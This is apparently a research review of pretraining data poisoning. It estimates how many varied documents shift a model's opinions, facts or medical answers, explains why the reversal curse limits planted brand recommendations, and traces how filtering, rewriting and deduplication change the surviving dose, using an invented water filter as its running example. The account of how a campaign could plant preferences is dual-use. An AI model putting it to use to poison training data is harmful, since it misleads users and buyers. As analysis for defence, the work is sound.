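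Zucchet and colleagues also found that once the model had learned facts about some people, it made confident but wrong predictions about people who weren't in its training data. When they fine-tuned it on new people, it took many steps to correct these predictions, and its recall of facts about the original people dropped sharply in the first few hundred steps.

### How many wordings are enough

Five versions were enough for the invented biographies, but later studies disagree about how many are needed. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned a model on facts about companies and found that the benefit of paraphrasing began to level off at about three versions per fact. *SPA* (2026) reports 58.2% accuracy with five rewrites of each Wikipedia passage and higher accuracy with 27. Its experiments used up to 3,200 rewrites per passage.

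These results may differ because a paraphrase of a single fact conveys only that fact, whereas a passage contains many, and each rewrite may make a different one easier to recall. A campaign to establish that the Brellin's cartridge lasts six months might need only a few wordings, while one to convey everything in its manual might need many more. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 documents for each invented entity in each language, though it notes that five versions had been enough in earlier work. Its documents average about 20 tokens, so 250 of them contain about as much text as three of Souly and colleagues' documents.

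Repeating one wording stops helping sooner than varying the wording does. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a single statement for between 24 and 192 steps. Longer training didn't make the model any better at applying the new fact or combining it with others. Training on 24 different examples for 192 steps worked much better.

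Too many copies of a text can make a model perform worse. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), performance improved for about 20 exposures to the same text, then fell sharply as the model overfitted. With nine paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. Paraphrasing helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and it slightly hurt performance at 1 billion. Its advantage also shrank as batch size grew, until copies did nearly as well as paraphrases.

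The paper uses batch size to reconcile earlier reports that seemed to conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li found that paraphrasing helped when they used batches of 96 sequences, whereas a study that found paraphrasing made factual learning worse used 2,048, as did Chang and colleagues. Batch size can't be the whole explanation, because larger batches barely helped copies when *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* tested the models on separate facts, and paraphrases didn't last longer than copies in the small-batch OLMo runs.

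A developer can also get more out of a single wording. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts part of the text a model reads while still training it to predict the original. On questions about companies, this reached 27.6% accuracy, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training on ten paraphrases, and used 15% as much computing power. Varied wordings probably help partly because they stop the model from relying on the exact words that came before, and corruption may do the same. Combining corruption with paraphrases worked best, so paraphrases seem to have some further benefit.

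These studies show how wording affects whether a model learns a fact, but not how many copies of one opinion it would take to outweigh a varied set of opposing ones. None of them planted a claim that other text contradicted, and most trained on far more concentrated text than a web corpus would contain.

### What 250 documents can mean

A corpus of 260 billion tokens takes about 62,000 steps at OLMo's usual batch size. If 250 documents were spread evenly through it, the model would train on one about every 250 steps. With batches a sixteenth of the size, the gap would be nearly 4,000 steps, and the model would lose more of what it gained from each document before reaching the next. Documents can also be too close together, as the planted passages were when they shared a batch in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

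A document's position in training also matters, because less training follows a document near the end, so less of its effect is lost. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is usually lower by then too. Chang and colleagues attribute the slower forgetting in the latest of their three versions of OLMo to its lower learning rate, because the difference disappeared when they gave all three the same rate. Text added last, like the Chinese news in the Llama 2 experiment, may therefore have a more lasting effect.

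If the 250 documents are copies, removing duplicates may leave only one of them in the corpus. If they all survive, the model may learn the paragraph but still be unable to answer questions about the filter. Varied customer reviews would probably reduce both problems. Repetition also limits what we can infer from the company experiment, where Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts to reach each dose. A preference learned from more varied praise might have survived instruction tuning better, since it would have been less likely to be tied to particular wordings. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with varied text.

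## Opinions and rankings compared with checkable facts

Most experiments that tested the effect of wording planted facts, such as where an invented person worked. The maker of the Brellin would probably rather plant an opinion, such as that the Brellin is better than the Tarnway. A model's answer to "which printer is better?" is probably easier to change than its answer to "which river is longer?" if the model has learned the fact about the rivers well. The best reason to expect this is that opinions often start closer to a tie. There is little evidence that planted text has a stronger effect on opinions than on facts.

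### Fifty products and fifty facts

Zhang and colleagues were the first to show that text planted in pretraining can shift a chatbot's default answers. They planted both opinions and checkable claims. They trained five models from scratch, with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from the open corpus Dolma. Conversations planted at random positions made up 0.1% of the tokens.

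Half of the 100 comparisons were about products, such as Netflix against Amazon Prime Video or Fitbit against Garmin. The other half were about facts. The planted answers included claims that Mont Blanc is higher than Everest, that the hippopotamus is heavier than the elephant, and that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. Zhang and colleagues wrote the conversations in the formats of five existing chatbots. They avoided the format they later used in post-training because an outsider would not know it.

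In post-training, the models trained first on example conversations and then, using direct preference optimisation, on pairs of better and worse replies. After each stage, the researchers ran the name-swap test on the ten held-out wordings of each comparison.

Answers about both products and facts shifted towards the planted side, and the shift survived both stages. Zhang and colleagues show its size in a bar chart with separate panels for products and facts. Both axes end at 25 percentage points, so neither shift can be much larger than that. They do not claim that one kind of answer shifted more than the other, and they saw no clear pattern by model size.

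A gap of a few points between products and facts would mean little. There are only 50 comparisons of each kind, so the score moves by two points if all ten wordings of one comparison flip. The number of models the researchers planned to release also implies only one training run for each model size and type of attack.

### The dose behind each comparison

Zhang and colleagues do not state how they divided the 100 million planted tokens among the 100 comparisons, but all 100, both product and factual, probably shared one model at each size and one token budget. The release plan lists 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training. Four of the settings are different doses of the gibberish backdoor and two are for two other backdoors, which leaves one for all the comparisons.

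If the split was even, each comparison received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, so the headline figure of 0.1% overstates the text behind any one claim by a factor of about 100. This estimate is an inference from the number of models.

A million tokens is still a lot of text about one comparison. A short question and answer takes perhaps 50 tokens, so the model would have trained on about 20,000 question-answer pairs for each comparison. With 40 wordings, each would have appeared about 500 times.

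Zhang and colleagues also found that 0.001% of the corpus was enough for the gibberish backdoor to survive post-training. They never lowered the dose for the comparisons, so their experiment doesn't establish a minimum for opinions or facts.

### Why an opinion might change more easily

One argument that opinions are easier to change than facts is that they have no single true answer. Genuine reviews of printers disagree, whereas genuine pages about rivers mostly agree that the Nile is longer than the Yangtze. If a model roughly follows the text, it should start near an even split between printers but strongly favor the Nile. A campaign would then need to shift the model much less to change its answer about printers.

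The last step fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that a false answer is easier to plant when it is more probable to begin with. They planted factual claims, but the starting probability probably matters at least as much for opinions.

It is less clear whether opinions about brands start near a tie. The clean models that Graf and colleagues tested scored only a little above 50% on company preferences, but an average near 50% can hide strong preferences. Suppose a clean model always favours Netflix over Amazon Prime Video and Garmin over Fitbit. If the experimenter happens to promote Netflix and Fitbit, the model's clean score is exactly 50%, although neither comparison is close. Choosing products at random, as Zhang and colleagues did, can hide strong preferences in the same way. To find near-ties, we would need the log-likelihood preference for each comparison separately.

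The political opinions that unaltered commercial models express can also depend on the language of the question, as Waight and colleagues found when they asked GPT-3.5 about China. A model may therefore have several default answers to one political question, and a campaign to change them could start with the model closer to evenly split in one language than in another.

Another argument is that a false fact conflicts with other things the model has learned. The claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile conflicts with what the model has learned about the rivers' lengths, while "HP is better than Epson" conflicts with almost nothing. This argument is partly right. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a model to prefer false capitals, its answers to yes-or-no questions still mostly favored the true capitals. An investigator could use such questions to expose a planted fact, but may have no similar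 way to expose a planted opinion.

But the linked facts did not preserve the default answer, since the same model almost always preferred the false capital in direct tests. A sample output printed by Zhang and colleagues also contains false linked facts. When asked after post-training whether Texas is larger than California, their 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller. It gave areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California, when the true figures are roughly 268,600 and 163,700. It also stated falsely that Texas is more densely populated. This is one chosen example from a fairly weak model, so it shows only that a false ranking can come with false figures that support it.

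### Why an opinion might be harder to change

A campaign has to compete with the large amount of existing commentary on well-known brands. The products that Zhang and colleagues name are all famous, and the planted preferences still took hold. However, as with Boeing and Airbus, little of the text about a famous brand may bear on how it compares with a rival.

The same is true of the factual comparisons. Few web pages state that Everest is taller than Mont Blanc, because readers already know it. A model has to infer it from the two heights or from descriptions of Everest as the highest mountain. The models in this experiment were poorly equipped to do that. Their training was 5% as long as the full training run for OLMo, the model family they copied. On a hard set of school science questions, most with four options, they scored between 21% and 25%, about the same as guessing. The fully trained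 7-billion-parameter OLMo scored 37%.

Many of the facts may therefore have been close to ties between competing answers in the clean models. I think this is the most serious limit on the experiment's comparison of the two kinds of claim, because it may have compared opinions with half-learned facts. A large commercial model has learned the height of Everest far more securely.

Developers may also train chatbots to stay neutral between brands, parties or countries, but they want right answers to factual questions, such as those about rivers. Neutrality training could therefore make opinions harder to change than facts. The name-swap test cannot detect this effect because it ignores replies that decline to choose, so a model that refuses nearly every time could still score as though it had adopted the planted preference. The loss of company preferences during instruction tuning does not settle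 whether opinions are harder to change than facts, because Graf and colleagues planted no facts for comparison.

A fair test would plant opinions and facts of equal starting strength in the same model, let it answer freely, and count refusals as well as choices. If training for neutrality protects opinions, a planted preference should appear in the name-swap score but seldom in the model's answers to users.

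### A near-tie and a fact held at 99%

The starting point matters so much because probability is a poor measure of how hard the planted text has pushed. A better measure is the log-odds, which for a probability p are

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)).

When a model has only two possible answers, the log-odds of one answer equal its log-likelihood minus the other's. If the model gets a fact right 99% of the time, the false answer has a probability of 1%, or log-odds of −4.6.

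As an illustration, suppose a model initially gives a 49% probability that the Brellin is better than the Tarnway and a 1% probability that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Suppose planted text then adds the same amount to the log-odds of both claims.

| Amount added to the log-odds | "The Brellin is better" | "The Yangtze is longer" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 51.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 72% | 2.7% |
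| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 50% |

Adding 0.1 to the log-odds is enough to reverse the product comparison. If the chatbot always writes its most probable answer, every user who asks will now read that the Brellin is better. The same addition leaves the river answer unchanged. Reversing the river answer takes an addition of 4.6, which multiplies the odds by about 99.

Longer rankings can be even more sensitive. Suppose a user names five filters and asks for the best, and the model picks each with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. The scores are 0 for the Brellin and 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for its rivals. The Brellin is last, with a probability of 18%. If planted text adds 0.25 to its score, the Brellin comes first, with a probability of 22%. It has gone from the bottom of the list to the top on a gain of four points. (Questions that name no candidate raise a further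 difficulty, because the model first has to think of the Brellin.)

Near-ties also affect how to read Zhang and colleagues' scores, which count reversals and ignore the size of each shift. If answers about products had clearly reversed more often than answers about facts, that would not have shown that planted text shifts opinions more, because more of the products may have started near a tie. The difference would still have mattered to buyers, who care which printer the chatbot names.

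Enough false text can change a model's answers even about facts it has learned well, as Churina and colleagues found when they trained models on mostly false text. A small change that would hardly matter for a question about rivers could be dangerous for one about the dose of a drug. If a model samples its answers and the probability of a false one rises from 1% to 2.7%, about 17,000 more users in every million will receive it.

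### False medical text

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted in training data articles that contradicted accepted medical guidance. They first trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens, of which the false articles made up 0.5% or 1%. The articles covered selected terms in general medicine, neurosurgery and medication, and untargeted terms served as controls. Later tests focused on vaccines, used smaller shares of false articles, and included a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 104.7 billion tokens.

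In a test that differed from a name-swap comparison, the researchers had the models complete openings such as a medical term followed by "risks" or "treatment". People then reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages for harmful content. A passage could count as harmful without repeating any particular planted claim.

The lowest dose that significantly raised the share of harmful passages was 0.001% of training tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that one million planted tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This presumably means 4.8 percentage points, because a review of hundreds of passages could not reliably detect a relative rise that small. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose. The 4.8% and 7% figures may describe different models, since only the larger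 model trained on about 100 billion tokens.

This is close to the amount of text that Zhang and colleagues probably used for each product or factual comparison. In both experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 100 billion tokens, about a million of which pushed it in one direction on one subject, and its answers changed measurably. We cannot rank the subjects by how easily the model's answers change, because one score counts comparisons won and the other counts harmful passages.

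A report of a 4.8-point rise in harmful passages should always include the clean model's rate, because the same rise can mean different changes in log-odds. If 5% of the clean model's passages were harmful, a rise to 9.8% would add 0.72 to the log-odds. The same addition would move an evenly balanced product comparison from 50% to 67%. If the clean rate were 20%, a rise to 24.8% would add only 0.28, enough to move the product comparison from 50% to 57%. Both clean rates are invented for illustration.

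The planted articles competed with a large amount of other text on the same topics. The 60 medical terms in the main experiments averaged well over 200,000 mentions each in the Pile, the open corpus used to count them, according to a news report reposted in Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. Most mentions of medical terms in the Pile came from PubMed, a collection of biomedical research. But several test prompts asked whether vaccines are dangerous, which most pages that mention vaccines do not discuss, so false claims may have made up a much larger share of the text on that question. The high counts therefore may not be strong evidence against the view that the share of text on a topic determines a model's answer.

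TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical topics that the false articles had not targeted. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the models' scores on language benchmarks stayed the same, so these standard tests did not reveal the problem.

Alber and colleagues tried to repair the models in three ways. They added an instruction to keep to the best evidence, supplied a relevant research abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful passages. This is weak evidence that repair is impossible, because the models had never learned to follow instructions, as the researchers acknowledge, and the search for abstracts found only nine different ones. Commercial chatbots also go through far more post-training.

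Another medical experiment found models harder to change. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a small number of planted examples to the fine-tuning data of compact medical models and found that plain overwriting of medical knowledge was ineffective. This need not conflict with the earlier result, because a few examples may be too few to reverse a fact the model already knows, while a million tokens in pretraining may be enough to make some harmful passages more common without reversing any facts.

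Medical claims, unlike opinions, can be checked against known facts. Alber and colleagues built a filter that breaks a model's output into simple statements, such as that a drug may treat a disease, and compares them with a database of 416,302 medical relationships. The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Because it checks the model's output, no one has to find the planted text. No database could do the same for the claim that the Brellin is better than the Tarnway. A developer could compare that claim with reviews, but if most of the reviews are planted too, they will support it.

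## Why the direction of a statement matters for recommendations

When a buyer asks only which kitchen water filter to get, a model can recommend the Brellin only if it can produce the name from the category. Text that praises the Brellin may not teach it to do that.

### The reversal curse

If the training text says that A is B, a language model can usually learn to continue "A is" with B, but it often can't answer "Who is B?" with A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of the fictional "A Journey Through Time". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. Each statement appeared in 30 wordings. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

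| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description that had always followed a name in training, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reversed facts even weakly. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on more examples or on additional celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders.

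Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It was correct 79% of the time, naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, for example. When asked for the child of each parent in the 1,573 correct pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. This test is less controlled, because the researchers could not see what GPT-4's training text contained about these families, and the model may have learned to withhold personal information. But Llama models without any post-training showed the same asymmetry.

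Allen-Zhu and Li ran a similar experiment on models trained from scratch, which is more relevant because fine-tuning is an imperfect stand-in for pretraining. They trained the models on biographies of invented people that opened with the person's name, then supplied all the other details, including the birth date, birthplace, university and employer, and asked for the name. Even models that had trained on varied biographies, and could answer questions about a named person, almost never gave the right first name. Larger models failed too, as did models that had practised on reversed questions about other people. Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some of the details before the name.

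### Why the name is left out

Pretraining scores a model on each token, given the tokens before it:

log p(text) = log p(token₁) + log p(token₂ | token₁) + log p(token₃ | token₁, token₂) + …

Training a model on "The Brellin is a reliable water filter" adjusts what it predicts after reading "Brellin", because the words "reliable water filter" come after the name. The sentence also trains the model to predict the name, but only from the word "The", not from "a reliable water filter is the". This may make the name slightly more probable in general without tying it to water filters.

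Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A so that it carries information about B. Changing the representation of B could also be useful, but the update depends only on predicting B from A, not on any later need to predict A from B. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer model. After training on forward facts alone, the model gives every candidate name the same score when the question is reversed.

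### What newer training methods change

The reversal curse depends heavily on the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, and 0% for Llama, which learns by next-token prediction.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines which part of gap-filling training helps a model answer reversed questions. With ordinary next-token training, Gemma 3, an open model with 4 billion parameters, scored near zero on reversed questions about invented celebrities. When the researchers hid some words and trained the model to restore them, it scored 45.0%. The score fell back to 0% when they hid other words but never the names, so the model had to practise predicting the name. Even in the successful models, the internal activity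 for a fact stayed far from the activity for its reverse, which suggests that the models stored the two directions separately. If so, a document that teaches a model what the Brellin is like counts little or not at all toward the amount of text needed to change its answer about which filter to buy.

Changing the training text can also help models answer reversed questions. Ma and colleagues raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these questions from near zero to about 50% by adding sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The method worked almost perfectly for one-token names but only 10% of the time for three-token names. An invented brand name like "Brellin" would probably take several tokens.

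A more direct remedy is to add the missing order to the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argue that more web text alone will not fix the problem, because most things appear rarely in a corpus of any size. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, had a language model write out reversals and other inferences from the training text. Fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on both the original text and these additions raised its accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to a high level. A developer who rewrote web pages in this way could add the missing order for the Brellin without intending to promote it.

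These experiments show that developers can reduce the curse, but they don't show how much it still affects the largest current chatbots, whose developers may already use such methods.

### One filter, three questions

Suppose someone plants 250 pages that say "The Brellin is a reliable water filter" in various ways, always with the name first. The model's answer could depend heavily on which of three questions a buyer asks.

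| Question | What the model has to predict | Main competition |
|---|---|---|
| What is the Brellin like? | A verdict, given the name | Other text about the Brellin |
| Is the Brellin better than the Tarnway? | One of two names in the question | Text about the two filters |
| Which kitchen water filter should I buy? | A name, given the category | Text recommending any kitchen water filter |

The statements in the planted pages are in the right order for a question that asks the model to describe the Brellin. If the only other text about it is 20 genuine pages, all critical, frequency matching gives the planted verdict a probability of 93%.

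When a question names both the Brellin and a rival, the model doesn't have to recall either name, but it may still have trouble comparing what it has learned about them. Allen-Zhu and Li gave 100 university subjects an arbitrary ranking and trained models to identify which of two people had studied the higher-ranked one. The models had already learned what each person studied. Even after training on examples from 50,000 people, they were right only 53.9% of the time when they answered immediately, barely better than guessing. Models that learned to write down both subjects first were right 99.6% of the time. Praise for the Brellin may therefore have more effect on a comparison if the chatbot first describes each filter.

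A famous rival would also have an advantage from its name alone. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three models on sets of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. A model may therefore start with a strong preference for a famous filter over an unknown one, unlike in some comparisons between two famous brands.

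A model asked to recommend a filter has to go from the category to the brand, but the planted pages put the brand first. This is harder than the reversed questions in the experiments because many filters are reliable, whereas only one person directed "A Journey Through Time". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of "A is B" does not always produce a valid reversal. In this case, "The Brellin is a reliable filter" does not imply that the Brellin is the filter to buy.

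Bayes' rule shows why even a model without the reversal curse might seldom name the Brellin:

P(Brellin | filter) = P(filter | Brellin) × P(Brellin) / P(filter)

P(filter | Brellin), the probability that a text mentioning the Brellin is about filters, may be close to 1. P(Brellin | filter), the probability that a text about filters mentions the Brellin, can still be tiny because most text about filters concerns other brands.

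Suppose the corpus has 10,000 genuine pages that recommend some other kitchen filter. If all 250 planted pages put the category before the product name, frequency matching gives the Brellin a probability of 2.4%. If only 25 do, and the model learns nothing in this direction from the other 225, the probability is 0.25%. These page counts are invented, but they show that a product can be in a data void even when its category is well covered. Thin coverage of the Brellin makes it easier to change how the model describes the filter, but does little to make the model recommend it.

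### What models recommend when nobody has planted anything

The brand a model recommends often differs from the one it recalls most easily. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories and also to recommend one. The two answers differed in 26 categories. For running shoes, the models named Nike but recommended Brooks. The named brands were market leaders, while the recommended ones were mostly niche or specialist.

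In three open training pipelines, Parikh found that pretraining had already linked the recommended brand to advice. This suggests that recommendations depend more on a brand's place in text that gives advice than on how often its name appears. That could help a small brand that buying guides praise, but the model would still have to be able to recall the Brellin's name, and models recall rarely mentioned things poorly.

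Post-training can then change the recommendation. In all three pipelines, preference optimisation shifted brand recommendations by 11 to 24 points, although the preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh suspects that the trained model picks up the biases of the judge models used to decide which answers are better. A planted recommendation could therefore weaken or strengthen in post-training for reasons unrelated to the planted text.

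### The missing experiment

Zhang et al. and Graf et al. named both rivals in their test questions, so their experiments do not show what happens when a user asks for a recommendation.

Some of their planted text did put the topic before the name, as a recommendation does. One of Graf and colleagues' sample questions is "Which planes do pilots prefer flying, Boeing or Airbus?" Pretraining on this question trains the model to predict "Boeing" after words about pilots and planes. Neither paper reports asking the same models which planes pilots prefer without giving any names in the question. No published study appears to have planted text in pretraining and then measured open recommendations.

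The closest experiment changed fine-tuning, a later stage of training than pretraining. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) planted answers that mentioned McDonald's in 1% to 10% of a model's fine-tuning examples. The model then mentioned McDonald's in reply to questions that did not, including a request for famous Swedish companies. Larger models were more susceptible. This shows that training can make a model mention a brand unprompted, but the planted examples already put the brand after the question, as a recommendation does, and they made up a far larger share of the training data than web pages about one product could.

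Measuring open recommendations is not especially hard. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) asked six models for up to five brands in each of five categories, 40 times each, with no information about the buyer. It then repeated the requests with detailed descriptions of buyers' needs. A brand that never appears in answers to the plain request might still appear when the buyer describes a particular need, so a test of planted text should include both kinds of question.

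### How a model can get from the category to the brand

Ordinary web text often puts the category before the name as well as after it. A buying guide titled "The best kitchen water filters" puts the category before every brand it lists, and a forum thread may begin with a request for a filter and end with a name. Even a sentence that starts with "The Brellin" can teach the model to predict the name from the category if it appears under a heading about water filters. Berglund and colleagues accept that this variety may hide the reversal curse for much useful information. They also note that many subjects receive few mentions, so some facts will rarely appear in the reverse order. This is more likely for an obscure filter than for a famous one.

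Related text may help too. Lampinen and colleagues trained a model on a large set of connected facts about invented categories, and it answered some reversed questions better than chance. They suggest that other facts helped the model reach the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may come to associate eagles with birds in both directions. Text about limescale, cartridges or kitchen taps could similarly help a model connect water filters with the Brellin.

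A chatbot that reasons before answering can sometimes reach an answer through an intermediate step. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could identify the Bible verse before a given one by first writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because the numbers appear both before and after the verses in web text. For a filter such as the Brellin, the intermediate step might be a famous rival, the Tarnway. If enough pages say that people who dislike the Tarnway often buy the Brellin, a chatbot that thinks of the Tarnway could then recall the Brellin. Longer reasoning helps less if no text leads to the filter's name.

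Retrieval avoids the problem more directly. When Lampinen and colleagues put all the statements about invented celebrities in the prompt, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements left its accuracy near zero. A chatbot that finds a page praising the Brellin can therefore recommend it even if every sentence on the page starts with its name. But the search has to find that page when someone types only "best kitchen water filter", and many other pages compete for that query.

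## How filtering, deduplication and source weighting change the dose

Developers discard most of the text they collect and train on some of the rest several times. The effective dose can therefore be much smaller than the amount of text someone publishes, or several times larger.

### From the crawl to the corpus

The Allen Institute for AI documented the Dolma 3 pipeline unusually well. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how many web documents remained after most stages. The last column of the table also draws on tests by Graf and colleagues, described below.

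| Stage | Web documents left | Effect on planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | 252.6 billion | Most comments stay, advertisements vanish |
| Rules and language filter | 38.7 billion | Most is lost, along with the page it is on |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 billion | Identical pages shrink to one |
| Near-duplicate removal | 9.8 billion | Nearly identical pages shrink to one |
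| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Long passages that recur across pages are cut |
| Quality weighting | Not comparable | The worst-scoring 40% is lost, the best is repeated up to seven times |

Text extraction turns a web page into plain text and drops menus and other clutter. Simple rules then remove pages that don't look like ordinary writing. Limits on length removed 40% of all crawled pages, limits on symbols 22%, and limits on repetition within a page 13%. The language filter keeps a page if a small classifier gives it at least a 65% probability of being in English.

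A quality classifier then scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developers chose as good examples. Neither the classifier nor the rules check whether the page is true, so a false but readable review of the Brellin can score as well as an accurate one.

Developers also disagree about what good text looks like. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection tested two widely used open classifiers on pages its team had labelled by hand. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.65 and 0.52. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91, though it was tested against Reflection's own labels. The fact that a page gets through one developer's pipeline is therefore weak evidence that it would get through another's.

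### The HalfLife analysis

Graf and colleagues used the Dolma 3 tools to estimate how often text added to a web page as a comment would reach a training corpus. Their analysis, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives curation)

They posted nothing on real websites. Instead, they took archived pages, replaced existing comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the pipeline. They had found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction. Of the pages that still contained a planted comment, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. That makes

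0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 = 0.055,

or 5.5% for curation as a whole. The overall estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013,

or 0.13% of crawled pages. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without a separate calculation, but the published stages support the lower figure.

The filters seem to have removed most of the planted comments for reasons unrelated to the comments themselves. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages survived curation, which they did not consider significantly different from the rate with planted comments. The rules and language filter together passed about 12% of the pages with planted comments, not far below the 15% of all crawled pages that passed the same stages in Dolma 3. These filters apply to whole pages, so a comment is usually kept or removed with its page.

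The researchers compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. However, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. Based on Dolma 3's figures, very roughly 9% of crawled pages would pass the rules, language and quality filters. If someone commented on every page with a comment section, planted text would appear on about 1.5% of the pages that passed.

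But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that at most 23% let people post without an account. Counting only those would lower the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03% of crawled pages, and from 1.5% to about 0.3% of the pages that passed. Moderators and spam filters, which the analysis could not detect, would lower it further. The adjusted figures are rough calculations that do not appear in the paper.

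Deduplication did not change survival, probably because the tool compared whole documents, and two different articles with the same comment under them still count as different documents.

### Rewriting and advertisements

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had passed the filters, one paragraph at a time. A planted claim that one product or company was better than another survived on 65.3% of 300 pages. A backdoor's trigger phrase survived on 6.7%, and random characters on 1.2%.

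Rewriting therefore protects against backdoors much better than against untriggered poisoning, because a careful paraphrase drops nonsensical text but keeps the claims. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, the 0.13% would fall to about 0.09%. A developer who kept the originals and added rewrites would train the model on each claim twice in different words, which can help the model learn it.

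Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Most slots were empty, because the advertising network fills them only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three quarters of the slots held an advertisement in a separate frame whose text was inaccessible from the page itself. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles and advertisements that site owners place themselves, so its result would not apply to a paid article about the Brellin.

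### Copies, near-copies and paraphrases

Whether 250 pages about the Brellin count as 250 documents or as one depends on how the developer's deduplication method defines a duplicate.

Exact deduplication computes a short code from each document's text and keeps one document per code. Changing a single character produces a different code, so this method catches only exact copies. These are very common on the web, partly because crawlers revisit the same pages. In Dolma 3, this step removed 67% of the documents that had passed the filters.

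Near-duplicate removal compares the short sequences of tokens that two documents contain. Their similarity is

J = (sequences found in both) / (sequences found in either).

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so most developers use a shortcut called MinHash. It gives each document a list of numbers, calculated so that any one number matches between two documents with probability J. Dolma 3 arranges 286 such numbers in 26 groups of 11, and treats two documents as possible duplicates if every number in at least one group matches. The probability of that is

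1 − (1 − J¹¹)²⁶,

which is about 90% when J is 0.8 and about 1% when J is 0.5. Dolma 3 then compares the possible duplicates more closely and keeps the most recently crawled version.

Near-duplicate removal catches a page that another site has copied under a new header. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) says that it is especially good at finding pages built from a template, including filler text that websites repeat to rank higher in search results. But it would keep all the reviews that customers write about the same product in their own words, because those reviews share very few five-token sequences.

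Dolma 3's last deduplication step searches documents for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, about 80 English words. It can remove a paragraph that appears on otherwise different pages. The HalfLife test did not include this step, but the planted comments averaged less than half that length, so it would probably have made little difference.

Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes using it on a collection of web pages about manufacturing. A small model turned each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers removed pages whose lists were very similar. Together with near-duplicate removal, this cut the collection by about 80%, even though the pages came from FineWeb, which its developers had already deduplicated.

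| Method | 250 identical pages | 250 pages with small edits | 250 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | One left | All left | All left |
| Near-duplicate | One left | Usually one or a few left | Nearly all left |
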